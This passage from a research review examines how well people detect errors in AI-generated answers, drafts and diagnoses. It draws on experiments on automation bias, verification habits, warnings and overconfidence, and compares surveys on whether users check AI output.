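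About three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted. One condition had no AI help. In another, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the third, Google's Gemini model broke the question into smaller parts and filled in answers where its confidence was high, and people could edit them.

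People got 62.5% of the questions right without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subdivided questions, so the help changed average accuracy very little. Shi and colleagues also split the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly on its own. Their percentages for Sonnet, scaled to 1,000 questions, are as follows.

| Correct human answers | Without help | With Sonnet's candidate answers |
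|---|---|---|
| 653 questions Sonnet got right | 498 (76%) | 546 (84%) |
| 347 questions Sonnet got wrong | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 (62.5%) | 617 (61.7%) |

Out of 1,000 answers, people gained 48 correct ones where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so the average fell by only 8 in 1,000. With Gemini's help, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong. People gained more correct answers than they lost overall, so average accuracy rose by two points even though they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors.

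For someone who already has the model, a correct human answer adds nothing on the 653 questions that Sonnet got right. Reviewers are useful on the other 347, where they corrected 127 answers unaided but only 71 after seeing Sonnet's suggestions. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%. Someone who could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the reviewers would score 78.0% with unaided reviewers, but only about 72% with reviewers who had seen Sonnet's suggestions.

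People working alone correctly identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one detailed set. People with AI help caught fewer, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subdivided questions, but they also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans.

Offering several answers did little to protect people from a bad one. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another candidate was right. Among people who picked a candidate, only 11% chose the right one on questions about lying and 16% on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among three. The candidates appeared in random order with no ranking shown, so people were not just choosing whichever answer came first. Perhaps Sonnet argued better for its top-ranked candidate, or the people and the model found the same wrong answer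 plausible.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate online study over the summer of 2026, and they cannot confirm from their records that people were assigned to conditions at random. The people who got help may therefore have differed from those who didn't. Lower ability in the helped group can't be the whole explanation, because that group should then have done worse on both kinds of question, but it did better where the model was right. A difference in how people used outside sources is harder to rule out, because most of the instructions did not specify whether searching the web was allowed.

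The questions are split by whether the model answered them correctly when working alone, so people may not have seen wrong advice on every question the model got wrong. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when they worked alone but not when they helped people. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is therefore an imperfect measure of how often people followed wrong advice, though it does show that people's errors came to overlap more with the model's.

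### Doctors who edit drafts

Much review at work consists of editing a draft rather than marking answers right or wrong. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes by nearly nine-tenths, from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than the *EduPanel* experts did, perhaps because speech recognition often leaves garbled words or phrases that are unusually easy to see. Omissions can be particularly hard to identify, according to the same review. Editing also takes time. Clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, while one comparison found that the software produced a first draft of a 15-minute consultation in about a minute.

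Biro and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, used the planted-error method in a simulation in which primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. A miss is easy to define in a task like this because the error is still there when the doctor sends the message. False alarms are much harder to count. A doctor who rewrites a correct sentence may have thought it was wrong or may only have disliked its tone, and the edit looks the same either way. To calculate d' for people who edit drafts, a researcher has to ask them why they made each change or have them mark errors separately.

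### What raises and lowers the catch rate

Larger errors are easier to catch. In *EduPanel*, d' doubles from 0.7 for the smallest planted errors to 1.4 for the largest, assuming a 10% false-alarm rate for both. The experts also caught a larger share of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%), but there were only 9 generous and 17 harsh errors, so the difference may come from the particular videos.

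Reviewers catch more errors when they have expertise in the subject of the error. One *EduPanel* video, on cell division, put DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video. Their expertise was in teaching, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did have the relevant expertise, and when an AI suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as their inexperienced colleagues.

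Beck and colleagues found that crowdworkers checked figures less accurately when doing so required knowing how a company's emissions are counted. They corrected 82% of slips such as a confused digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, which they could find by reading the table. They corrected only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counted as a company's emissions, although the rules were printed at the bottom of the screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that required them to know about two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds.

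These crowdworkers, with no special training, caught digit slips far more often than university experts caught bad ratings of teaching. This is most likely because a figure can be checked against the table, whereas the *EduPanel* experts agreed only moderately with one another about the videos before they had seen any AI scores. Errors are even harder to catch when there is nothing visible to compare, such as when the tool leaves a symptom out of a note or writes code that runs without an error message but gives the wrong result.

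The information shown alongside AI output also affects how well reviewers catch errors. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier, while an explanation without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In one study they cite, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors on three different tasks. The wrong kind of help can make reviewers do much worse. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people answering factual questions that called for a web search scored 26.3 points lower with candidate answers from a model that could not search.

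The housing analyst's 8.4% in place of 4.8% is a digit mix-up, a kind of error that Beck's crowdworkers corrected 82% of the time. But the crowdworkers had been asked whether the figure was correct, and they had the right number on the same screen. The analyst would have had to think to check the figure and then find the table.

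## Two ways to miss an error: not looking, and looking without seeing

A person can miss a tool's error because she never looks at the evidence that contradicts it, or because she looks and doesn't notice the contradiction. The housing analyst never opened the statistics office's table. If she had read 4.8% there and returned to the draft without noticing that it said 8.4%, the brief would have contained the same mistake, but preventing it would have required a different method.

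The catch rate depends on both steps:

catch rate = share of errors where the reviewer consults the evidence × share of those where she registers the contradiction

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hurried reviewer checks the source for half of the tool's errors and notices 80% of the contradictions there, while an inattentive reviewer always checks the source but notices only 40% of the contradictions. Both catch 40% of the errors. A rule that everyone must open the source could raise the hurried reviewer's catch rate to 80%, but it wouldn't help the inattentive reviewer, who already opens it. Training in how to compare a source with a draft could help the inattentive reviewer a great deal, but it couldn't raise the hurried reviewer's catch rate above 50%, because that reviewer would still check the source for only half of the errors. The 80% figure is optimistic, because someone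 who opens a source only to obey a rule may not read it carefully.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe another cause of commission errors, in which the operator sees that other information contradicts the aid but decides to trust the aid anyway. She needs to know which source is more reliable, so getting her to look harder won't help.

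### Not looking

Manzey's group in Berlin studied checking with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system runs automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and, in most versions, suggests a repair. In the 2012 experiments, the readings that could confirm the diagnosis stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses, so the researchers could compare the readings an operator opened with the ones she needed.

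Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used essentially the same task to measure how completely operators checked a diagnosis before accepting it. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a rate of 75% in a similar experiment. Each experiment had only 24 participants and the results were far apart, so neither rate is a good guide to other settings.

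The pattern behind the errors was more consistent. Operators who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who had opened all the necessary readings made the error. Manzey and colleagues infer that most of these errors came from not looking. They are probably right, but the operators chose how much to check, so those who checked thoroughly may also have been better at the task.

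People who can check a chatbot's answer on the web don't necessarily do so when it is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further or consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people visited at least one non-AI website for each question, and 63 never visited one. Only the other 54 checked some questions and not others.

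Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened such a page. The strongest predictor was how much they trusted chatbots in general, though they were also somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Most participants described themselves as more selective than this. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, 115 said they checked under certain conditions. Some of them may have meant checking with another AI tool, which 63 "non-checkers" could also have done. Only 13% of participants used no source beyond the answer they were shown. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they would have to install the extension.

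If checking is mostly a habit, labeling some answers as doubtful may not change much, because such labels are meant for people who decide case by case whether to check. They could still help the 54 people who decided that way.

### Looking less without deferring more

People who look less do not always follow the tool more. The fact-checkers in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) looked less and still followed the AI too little. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false, earning 35 cents for each correct judgement plus a chance at a larger prize. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, which the researchers had derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Participants knew that the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements given an 80% chance of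 being true were true.

People sensibly spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. But when the AI put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have got more statements right by following it. Across all the statements, they were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues trace most of the loss to people trusting their own information too much. In their model of how participants combined the AI's probability with what they knew or had found, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting participants' distrust of the AI. The reduced effort did little damage to the quality of people's own information, except on statements the AI rated as probably false.

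So time spent checking is a poor measure of deference. People rushed through the cases where the AI was confident, which might look like accepting everything, but they were overruling it too often. But these accuracy figures average over cases where a confident AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so they can't show how many of its confident errors people caught. The participants were also amateurs who saw only a probability, and a fluent paragraph without a number might well have persuaded more of them.

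### Looking without seeing

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues examined the causes of commission errors. Some operators had opened the relevant readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis. The researchers attribute part of this to operators deliberately discounting the readings and part to what they call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which the operator pays too little attention to the contradictory reading to notice what it implies.

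A record of clicks cannot distinguish these two explanations, because an operator who overruled a reading would leave the same record as one who never took it in. Asking an operator afterwards what the reading was would help but not settle the question, because she might report the value she expected to see. Some of the pilots in Mosier's simulator "remembered" confirming cues that had never appeared. Eye tracking would not settle it either, because it shows only that the evidence was in view.

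In a study by Sarter and Schroeder, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, an aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the aircraft's wings or its tailplane. When the aid was wrong, the aircraft's movements contradicted it, and the pilots could feel them without having to look anything up. They still did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they inadvertently followed its advice. Making the evidence easier to reach would not have helped, since they could already feel it. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response than when it only named the problem.

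In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer and settled for any page that agreed with it, which would be a form of looking without seeing. But the pages themselves may have misled people, because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. When asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, for example, the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela. A participant who checked Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries would have found Venezuela ranked above Colombia, the answer the researchers counted as correct, and reading the article attentively would have made them more confident in the error.

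The effect of the chatbot's tone is better evidence that people who do check can still miss mistakes. Half of the participants used a version that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", while the others used a neutral version. The first group agreed with wrong answers more often but was no less likely to consult other sources. The difference in agreement was only modestly significant for wrong answers, and it could have been due to chance when right and wrong answers were counted together.

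### Rarer errors from better tools

In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in 2005. A searcher who almost never finds anything may stop looking sooner, which is a case of not looking. She may also need to see something more suspicious before she reports it, which should lower both her false-alarm rate and her catch rate. Making her search longer would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

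If the effect carries over to reviewing AI output, people will catch a smaller share of errors as tools improve. The number of errors that get through could still fall, because the tool makes fewer, but for a careful reviewer it could rise. In an invented example, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors from a tool that is wrong 10% of the time misses errors in 1% of outputs. If a new tool is wrong 2% of the time and her catch rate falls to 40%, she misses errors in 1.2%.

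The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions from an existing collection that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models answered most of them correctly. They therefore wrote five of their six questions themselves, choosing ones where sources conflict or where a detail of the wording changes the answer. Agarwal and colleagues had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They inspected 20 cases where it disagreed with the official label on their statements, and judged the label wrong or ambiguous in 12. Reviewers who look at errors like these may still not see them, because even establishing the right answer takes effort.

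Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what their participants would contribute alongside the newer model:

| Share of statements judged correctly | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the AI's probability and decide every case | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |

In predictions for a sample of 5,000 statements, people who decided every case would do slightly better than GPT-4o alone but 3.4 points worse than Sol alone. The best division of labour with Sol would have people decide 13.9% of the statements, for a gain of only 0.3 points. The researchers tested the division of labour with GPT-4o, where it beat letting people decide everything by 2.6 points, but nobody reviewed Sol's output. The prediction for Sol assumes that people would respond to a given probability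 from it exactly as people in 2024 responded to the same probability from GPT-4o. People might defer more after months of working with a tool that is nearly always right, which would raise their accuracy on most statements and lower it when the tool is wrong. If the AI decides whenever it is confident, nobody checks its confident errors.

We can learn little about rare errors from the experiments on AI advice, because researchers make errors common to have enough to study. The tool was wrong in 30% of the main cases that Dratsch's radiologists saw, in four of the seven tables that counted for Beck's crowdworkers, and in half of the answers that Yazan's participants saw. With a tool that is wrong once in 200 outputs, researchers would need people to review 20,000 outputs to see how they react to 100 errors. At a minute each, that would take more than 330 hours. For a direct test, researchers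 would also have to give people weeks or months to get used to the tool, and vary its error rate while keeping the errors equally hard to spot.

### Warnings

A warning that the tool makes mistakes gives people a reason to look. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with an invented medical task. Participants classified 60 images of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, with suggestions from an AI that systematically made the same kind of mistake. They then classified another 25 without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

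| Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | "20% wrong", "80% correct" or no information about the AI | Stressing the risk of error did more to reduce wrong answers and acquired bias than stressing accuracy |
| 198 | A general warning about AI errors and biases, or none | The warning reduced acquired bias |
| 243 | AI with a warning, AI without one, or a warning and no AI | The warning gave some protection, but people with AI still made more errors than people without it |

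The warnings helped, but people who used the AI still did worse than people working alone. People in an earlier study by Vicente and Matute had done this kind of task well without help, and each image was on the screen, so participants didn't have to search for the evidence. The warnings may have made participants study the images more carefully, or give more weight to what they would have seen anyway.

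Drawing on earlier research, Vicente and Matute write that telling users about a system's errors may lead them to verify more, but that nobody has clearly shown that it protects their decisions from wrong advice. This fits the distinction between looking and seeing. A warning at the start of a session may also wear off as users gain experience with the tool. *Verification Learning Theory*, a theoretical preprint by Trattner (2026), assumes that users gradually replace the error rate they were told with the one they observe. If so, a warning will wear off fastest with a tool that seldom makes a visible mistake, though Trattner has only simulated this process, not yet tested it on people.

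### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the tool's helps with both problems. They have to look at the evidence because there is nothing yet to copy, and they can then notice if the tool's answer differs from theirs. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong AI advice.

Answering before seeing the tool's answer doesn't help when the person's own answer is wrong in the same way, or when she lacks the knowledge to spot the error. The *EduPanel* experts scored every video before they saw the AI's scores, but this couldn't help them catch the video's mistake about cell division, because they didn't know enough to spot it. Scoring first may have helped them catch other errors, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

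This remedy could also lead people to make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. The fact-checkers in Agarwal's experiment trusted their own information too much even though they saw the AI's probability first. People who have already committed to an answer may be even more reluctant to give it up when the tool is right. A trial of this remedy therefore needs to report how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

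### Explanations

An explanation could make a contradiction easier to see by showing the step where the tool went wrong. But a person might also read the explanation instead of opening the source. Vicente and Matute report that explanations helped in some studies and increased reliance on wrong advice in others. A meta-analysis they cite found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

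Blanchard found that citations protect people better than unsourced explanations, which suggests one reason for the mixed results. A citation lets the reader check evidence outside the tool, while an unsourced explanation is only more of the tool's output and is probably wrong if the answer it explains is wrong.

People also seem to learn less from an explanation when a recommendation comes with it. In experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) that Trattner describes, people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw both a recommendation and an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right. This result is about what people learn for later cases, and is not direct evidence about whether they catch the error in front of them.

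### Meeting failures in training

People seem to check a tool more after experiencing its failures than after being told that it can fail. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, operators who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more completely, though not always completely enough. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues again found that failures affected operators more strongly than a run of correct advice did. Experiencing failures makes operators more likely to look at the readings, but nothing in these results suggests that it helps them understand what the readings mean.

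The effect of experiencing a failure can be narrow. Bahner and colleagues trained some operators with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm, and told the others only that it might. The first group monitored the system more closely and made fewer omission errors, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any better and followed wrong ones as often as before. They had apparently learned only that the aid's alarms were unreliable. Similarly, a programmer who has seen an AI agent invent a function name may start checking only function names.

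Seeing failures can also make people less willing to use a tool without making them better at catching its errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rates, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell in the right direction but by much less than the value did. This comparison is approximate because participants' own instructions to the tool also affected whether it succeeded.

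*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments and the newer work on warnings reduced errors but did not eliminate them, which is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The benefit may fade, because an operator who met several failures in an afternoon of training and then none in a year of work has a good deal of evidence that checking is a waste of time.

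## Self-report: what people can and cannot say about their own errors

The easiest way to find out how many of a tool's errors people accept is to ask them. But someone can accurately report such an error only if she noticed it or was told about it, still remembers it, knows that it came from the tool, and is willing to say so.

An error that fails any of these conditions goes unreported, so the losses multiply:

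share of errors reported = share noticed × share of those remembered × share of those traced to the tool × share of those disclosed

Suppose people notice half of the errors they accept, and each of the other three shares is 80% (invented figures). They would then report about 26% of the errors they accept. The formula leaves out mistakes that people made themselves but blame on the tool, which would raise the reported total.

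### Noticing, and estimating what one did not notice

People may be able to estimate how often they make errors even though they can't describe the ones they never noticed, so the first condition isn't true by definition. A programmer who can't point to a single bug in last month's code may still know from experience that about one in twenty of her changes contains one. If such estimates were right on average, researchers could learn error rates by asking people, even though the errors themselves stayed hidden.

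The estimates are well calibrated if people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose an editor approves 100 AI-written summaries and says she is 90% sure of each. If 90 of them are right, she is well calibrated. If only 70 are right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and anyone who believed her would expect 10 errors when there are 30.

Even if the editor were well calibrated, her ratings might not show which summaries were wrong. If she said she was 70% sure of each of 100 summaries and 70 were right, her calibration would be perfect, but her ratings wouldn't help anyone find the other 30. Researchers use a separate measure for how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. They pair a right answer with a wrong one from the same person and work out how often the right one received the higher confidence rating. A person who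 can't tell them apart scores 50%, and a person who always can scores 100%.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, measured both abilities. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT-4o open beside each problem. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

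On average, participants got 13.0 of 20 answers right but estimated 16.5. They believed they had made 3.5 errors when they had made 7, so a researcher relying on their estimates would have missed half the errors. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher rating only 62% of the time, and for 36 of the 246 people the ratings were no better than chance.

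Forgetting can't explain much of this, because participants gave their estimates straight after the task. Before they started, they had expected to get 16.0 right, so doing the problems hardly changed their minds. Afterwards they thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Perhaps they based their estimates of their own scores largely on their opinion of ChatGPT. People who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was small (0.21).

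A second experiment in the same paper makes it doubtful that AI caused the overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues gave the problems to 245 people who had ChatGPT and 207 who had no AI, and promised both groups a bonus for accurate estimates. The last three rows below are derived from the first two.

| Average out of 20 problems | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 13.31 | 9.71 |
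| Right answers, by participants' own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Errors | 6.69 | 10.29 |
| Errors, by participants' own estimate | 2.87 | 6.38 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. In the first experiment, the researchers had found more overestimation with AI, but they were comparing their participants with people from an earlier study. Comparing two groups within the same experiment gives better evidence, and the result suggests that people overrate their work on these problems with or without a chatbot.

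Self-reports are still unreliable for comparing the two groups. The people with ChatGPT made fewer errors but overestimated their performance by the same amount, so the number of errors they estimated was 43% of the actual number, compared with 62% for the people without AI. Comparing the groups' own estimates would therefore suggest that ChatGPT had cut errors by 55%, when it had cut them by 35%.

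In a newer experiment, people underestimated their performance instead. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports on 704 people who predicted their scores on a final test marked out of six. People who had worked without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they had predicted, and people who had used AI without added feedback scored 0.53 points higher. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The same two groups scored 75% and 70% on telling right answers from wrong ones, and the differences between the groups on this measure could also easily be due to chance. These percentages exclude people who got every answer right or every answer wrong, nearly half of each group.

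Predicting a test score is a different task from judging finished work, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But they mean a researcher can't correct a survey by subtracting a standard amount of overconfidence from every answer.

Security flaws are especially hard for people to judge in their own code, because an insecure program usually runs without any visible fault. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had people complete security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. A survey asking both groups how secure their code was would have ranked them in the wrong order, which is a worse error than ordinary overconfidence would cause.

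Not every experiment has found such a large effect on the code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a study of security practices among software professionals, cites both Perry's result and an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than people without them. That weakens the case that assistants make code much less secure, but it doesn't show whether the programmers knew how secure their code was. The same study also cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure AI suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. Perry's experiment shows that confidence and security can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do so for people who work with the coding agents of 2026.

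### Remembering

The best-known evidence on memory is a 1998 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. The automation gave a false warning of an engine fire, and the pilots acted on it, contrary to what they had said they would do in such a case. They later remembered cues that had not been there.

So the pilots were wrong about both what they would do and what they had seen. In a survey, false memories are a bigger problem than forgetting, because a pilot who forgets the episode leaves it out, while researchers would count one who remembers seeing confirming signs as an example of good practice.

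However, these pilots misremembered the evidence, which is different from forgetting the error. A pilot who later learns that there was no fire will probably remember for years that he responded to a false alarm. Memory may therefore be good enough to answer "Have you ever made a serious mistake with this system?" but much less reliable for "Did you check first?" If the charity analyst had learned from a colleague that the rent figure was wrong and corrected it in ten seconds, she might not recall such a small error in a survey six months later.

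Some researchers ask only about the past month because people forget less when asked sooner. Asking sooner doesn't help with errors that people never noticed, as the estimates of Fernandes's participants show.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of these, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination (a false but plausible statement by a model), 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. One unsure respondent had noticed none but couldn't rule out having been affected, and few people could answer more accurately.

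The questionnaire contained an example of a hallucination, and some respondents who had not known about the problem began to doubt everything they had used. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". These people now had good reason to think they had accepted false statements, but they still couldn't say which ones. If the researchers had asked about past errors before and after showing the example, the answers would probably have differed.

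### Tracing the error to the tool

A person who knows about an error may not know where it came from. Drafts often mix her own sentences with the tool's, and she may have used the tool more than she thinks.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) offers some evidence that people misjudge how much they use AI. Participants said they would prefer to use it for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate of use was 47%. On the easy versions, which included sums such as 27 + 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. If people also underestimate their AI use when they describe their working habits, they will attribute too few errors to AI. But the participants were stating a preference about tasks in front of them, and people may be more accurate when they recall what they did that morning.

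It is even harder to know whether the tool made a difference. Someone who says "I made a mistake because of AI" implies that she would have got it right without AI, but she has never seen the work she would have done without it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that shows how wrong people can be about such comparisons, though it concerned speed rather than errors.

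In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026).

These were experts working on code they knew well. But each of them did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two on the same task. METR's data don't allow that comparison either. Lijo (2026) re-analysed them in *Counting the Bandages* and found that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The average effect is much more certain. Lijo estimates a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how he averages the tasks, and 34% if he doesn't adjust for a chance imbalance between the tasks with AI and those without.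 All three estimates are far from a 20% speedup.

A developer who wonders whether she would have introduced a certain bug anyway also has only an impression to go on. Still, the trial doesn't show that the developers overlooked errors. Some may have been slower because they spent time finding and fixing the AI's mistakes.

The gap between belief and measurement may also have narrowed since then, because the tools have improved. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so declined to join or withheld some of their tasks. It thinks developers probably benefited more from AI in early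 2026 than a year earlier. A developer who says today that AI makes her faster is therefore more likely to be right than one who said so in early 2025, but she may still be wrong about how much.

### Being willing to say so

In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in hospitals. The units with more recorded errors were often those where people felt safe reporting them. A manager who ranked units by recorded errors could have ended up criticising the most honest ones, giving their staff a reason to stop reporting.

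A high error count can mean that a unit's staff report errors openly, as Edmondson's result suggests, or that they make many. She compared only a few units, which may have differed in other ways. To separate openness from carelessness, a researcher needs a count that doesn't depend on the staff's willingness to report, such as one from observers on the ward.

People who use AI at work may have another reason not to report errors. If the employer restricts chatbots, an employee who reports an error in a chatbot's draft also admits that she broke the rules. Even where AI is allowed, she may worry that a colleague will ask why she didn't read the draft.

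When people answer anonymously and have nothing to lose, though, many admit to relying heavily on AI or to making mistakes because of it. In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 59% of participants gave answers that showed heavy reliance on ChatGPT, and some said they had "blindly trusted" it. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which more than half of employees reported mistakes at work from relying too much on AI output. People probably leave fewer known errors out of an anonymous survey than out of an employer's error log, but the errors they never noticed are missing from both.

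### Why surveys about checking disagree

Even when people are willing to answer, their answers depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question. Two of those versions failed to produce roughly matching answers, although METR had designed them to do so.

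Surveys about checking AI output differ even more. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* reports that 24% of workers verify an AI answer before acting on it, based on a survey of 2,000 UK workers commissioned by O'Reilly, a company that sells training. In the KPMG and Melbourne survey, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Ryser and colleagues also cite an index by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content.

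Two academic surveys seem to show the opposite. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports that 84.6% of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria cross-check what AI tools tell them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94.7% of 1,000 American users verify chatbot answers some of the time.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
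|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | UK workers | People who verify an answer before acting on it | 24% |
| EY | AI users | People who regularly verify AI content | Under a third |
| KPMG and Melbourne | Employees worldwide | People who rely on output without checking its accuracy | 66% |
| Oyemike and colleagues | AI users in Kenya and Nigeria | People who name any outside source they use for checking | 84.6% |
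| Warren and colleagues | Americans who use AI at least monthly | People who verify sometimes but not always | 94.7% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the figures count different things. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 947 people verified some of the time, 39 never did and 14 always did. A journalist could use these data to report truthfully either that 96% of users verify AI answers or that 99% accept some answers unchecked. The 66% in the KPMG survey is compatible with both, because someone who checks some answers and not others belongs in all three groups.

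Some of the surveys also define checking loosely. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, including discussing the topic with a friend and asking the chatbot how confident it was. Oyemike and colleagues counted anyone who named an outside source as a verifier, however rarely that person used it. The EY question was stricter because it asked about checking "regularly", which excludes people who check only now and then. TechRadar doesn't give the wording of O'Reilly's question, so the 24% it reports could be people who verify every answer or people who usually do.

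The respondents differ as well. Oyemike and colleagues recruited theirs through social media and professional networks, and 95% were under 35. Employees answering about their jobs may have different tasks in mind than people who ask a chatbot about gardening. Because so much else differs, the figures can't show whether Kenyans check more than Britons do.

People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, even when they are sincere. Most of Yazan's participants seem to have done this when they said they chose which answers to check. Warren's respondents gave an average agreement of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that they often double-check AI answers, and 3.1 to the statement that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false. Someone could agree with both if she often came across information that seemed false.

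### What a count of reported mistakes can mean

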